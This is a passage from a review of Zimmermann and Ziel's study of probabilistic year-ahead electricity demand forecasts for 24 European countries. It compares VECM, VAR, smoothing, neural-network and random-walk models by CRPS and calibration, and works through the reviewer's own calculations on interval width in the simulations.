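| Netherlands | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Poland | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Slovakia | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
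| Sum of all 24 countries | 12.21 | 12.37 | 12.68 | 13.11 | 16.88 |

The VECM has the lowest sum, but only by 1.3% compared with the VAR. It is the best model in 13 countries and ties with the VAR for best in Austria and Bulgaria. It does particularly well in Slovakia and Poland, where its CRPS is 11% and 9% below the VAR's. The VAR is better in France and Sweden, and smoothing is best in Germany and Belgium. In the Netherlands, none of the three models beats the seasonal random walk.

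France, Germany, Italy and Spain account for 58% of the VECM's sum, so the total mostly reflects the large countries. Averaging the percentage differences with equal weight for each country gives the VECM a similar lead of about 1.5%. The same pandemic and energy crisis affected all the countries, so the number in which the VECM does better is weaker evidence than it seems.

Zimmermann and Ziel report Diebold–Mariano tests for France and Germany. In France, the VAR is significantly better than every other model, including the VECM. In Germany, all three proposed models are significantly better than both benchmarks, but the difference between the VAR and smoothing is not significant at the 5% level. These tests do not cover the VECM's 1.3% lead in the total, which could easily be due to chance because the 50 forecasts overlap and come from only about five separate years.

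The seasonal random walk is a weak benchmark here. It uses no weather data, which matters most in France, where electric heating is common. France alone accounts for almost half of the VECM's total advantage over the random walk. The random walk's errors also follow an autoregression that is not constrained to be stationary, and some of the estimates were non-stationary. Over a year of hourly simulation, even a slightly explosive autoregression can produce a very wide spread of simulated values. Zimmermann and Ziel conclude that the benchmark, which had done well in their earlier study of point forecasts, does not suit this way of simulating.

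The neural network is a fairer comparison, and the VECM's sum is 7% lower than the network's. In some tests, the network produced unrealistic jumps around holidays, and these were larger on paths with extreme temperatures. It also has no state variable. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain comes from the VECM and how much from the other parts of the model.

### Calibration over the year

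The paper gives detailed calibration results for France and Germany. The VAR and the VECM are better calibrated in the first weeks than in the last weeks. Their quantiles tend to be too high in the last weeks, probably because demand fell during the pandemic and the energy crisis. The VAR's state returns to the average of the previous four years, so the VAR would predict a recovery that did not come in time.

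The smoothing model is better calibrated overall, especially for the lower quantiles, although its higher quantiles are too low at the start of the year and too high at the end. In France, however, its CRPS is significantly worse than the VAR's. Zimmermann and Ziel explain that the smoothing model carries the latest level through the whole year, so its errors are large when that level is wrong. Forecasts that are too high in one year and too low in another can offset each other in a reliability plot, but not in the CRPS.

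The plots do not account for the overlap between forecasts, as the paper acknowledges. At the end of the horizon, they are based on about five separate years, so a moderate departure from the diagonal is not clear evidence of a bad model.

French demand rose above all the plotted quantiles in the second week of the forecast made at the start of February 2023. The weather was mild when the forecast started, but temperatures then fell to their lowest of the year. Zimmermann and Ziel suggest that a week of simulated shocks was not enough to produce such a drop, and that the model may attribute part of the effect of cold weather to the season.

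The tests score each country separately. The sampled paths for France and Germany rise and fall together, but without an energy score or a score for total European demand, the tests don't show whether the paths move together as strongly as actual demand does. A grid operator would need such a test, which requires only the saved paths.

### Two choices in the simulation

Two details of the method affect the width of the simulated intervals for the state. The calculations that follow are not Zimmermann and Ziel's.

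The first is the divisor of the weekly covariance matrix. The paper divides the sum of squared residuals by the number of weeks minus one. Four years contain 208 weeks, and two lags leave 206 for estimation, so the divisor is 205. But each VAR equation has 48 coefficients, two for each of the 24 countries, which leaves only 158 degrees of freedom. The estimated variances are then

158/205 = 0.77

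of what they should be on average. That is 23% too small, because least squares makes the residuals smaller than the true shocks. The standard deviations are 12% too small, and a one-week 90% interval for the state would contain about 85% of outcomes. The large-sample approximation for coefficient error raises the true forecast variance by another factor of 254/206, which lowers coverage to about 81%. The VECM has almost as many coefficients, so its intervals have nearly the same problem.

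The effect on demand itself is smaller, because temperature and the short-term remainder also contribute to the spread, and the correction barely changes their covariance matrices. Even if a country's short-term model used all 1,344 possible lags, it would have about 33,600 hourly observations to estimate them, so the uncorrected variance would be only 4% too small.

A standard deviation that is 12% too small raises the average CRPS by only about 0.4%. Correcting the divisor would therefore hardly change the ranking of the models, but it would widen the tails that matter for planning. It would not correct the high quantiles at the end of the year, which depend mainly on the forecast's level.

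The second detail concerns the smoothing model. The paper prints its simulated forecast for h weeks ahead as the last estimated level and seasonal effect plus one new shock:

x(T+h) = level(T) + seasonal effect + u(T+h)

The level stays fixed at its value at the forecast origin, so the spread is the same after one week as after 52. This contradicts the model's own assumption that each shock moves the level permanently by a fraction α of its size. If the simulation updates the level after every shock, the variance for up to 52 weeks ahead is

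σ²[1 + (h − 1)α²]

The standard deviation in week 52 is 1.74 times that in week 1 when α = 0.2, and 3.7 times when α = 0.5.

The paper's results suggest that the code did update the level. For the Christmas period of 2023, almost 11 months ahead, the highest simulated state adds about 13 GW to French demand. Under the printed formula, the weekly shocks would largely cancel over a month, so the highest of 200 paths would average 13 GW only if a single week's shock had a standard deviation of about 10 GW, nearly a fifth of average French demand. The printed formula is therefore probably incomplete, and copying it literally would give intervals that are far too narrow late in the year.

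The same scenario shows how much extreme risks depend on the assumption about unit roots. In the VAR, the simulated state changes French demand over that Christmas by between −2 and 3 GW, compared with up to 13 GW in the smoothing model. Over several past winters, the state explained only 1 to 2 GW. The two models' worst cases differ by about 10 GW, although their average CRPS for France differs by less than 5%.
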